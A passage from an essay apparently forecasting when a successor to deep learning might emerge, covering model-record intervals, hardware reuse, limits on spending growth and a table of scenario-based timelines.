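Software is replaced much faster than machinery. A power station runs for decades, while a company can switch its customers to a new model by changing what runs on its servers. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen reasoning models set a new record on Epoch's index, one every 53 days on average. As a rough rule, a plateau becomes suspicious after three times the average wait, so five months without a record would be a reason to look for trouble. But GPT-4 held the record for a year, so even a five-month gap might be a false alarm.

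A successor could also reuse the old paradigm's equipment, whereas jets could not reuse piston engines. A new architecture that, like present neural networks, needs mostly matrix multiplication could run immediately on the GPUs in existing data centres, but one that worked on another principle might not. One of Alexander's readers thought that the human brain owes its efficiency to analog computing, in which quantities vary continuously instead of in digital steps. If AGI needed analog computing, the laboratories' chips would be of little use, and the right comparison would be the whole era of digital computing, which has lasted some eighty years.

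Spending is the largest difference, because it cannot keep growing as it has. If computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and the cost of computing falls at a continuous rate of 36% a year, spending grows about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, an industry that spent 0.5% of the world's output this year would need all of it in just over six years. Shortages of power or capital, or local opposition, could stop this growth sooner. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. However, an Epoch AI report that Google DeepMind commissioned found that the obstacles to scaling until 2030 can probably be overcome.

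The date when growth slows changes the effort clock more than any other assumption:

| How long AI research effort keeps tripling before it levels off | 25% chance of a successor to deep learning | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 years | 54 years |
| 2 years | 5 years | 19 years |
| 3 years | 3 years | 8 years |
| Indefinitely | 3 years | 5 years |
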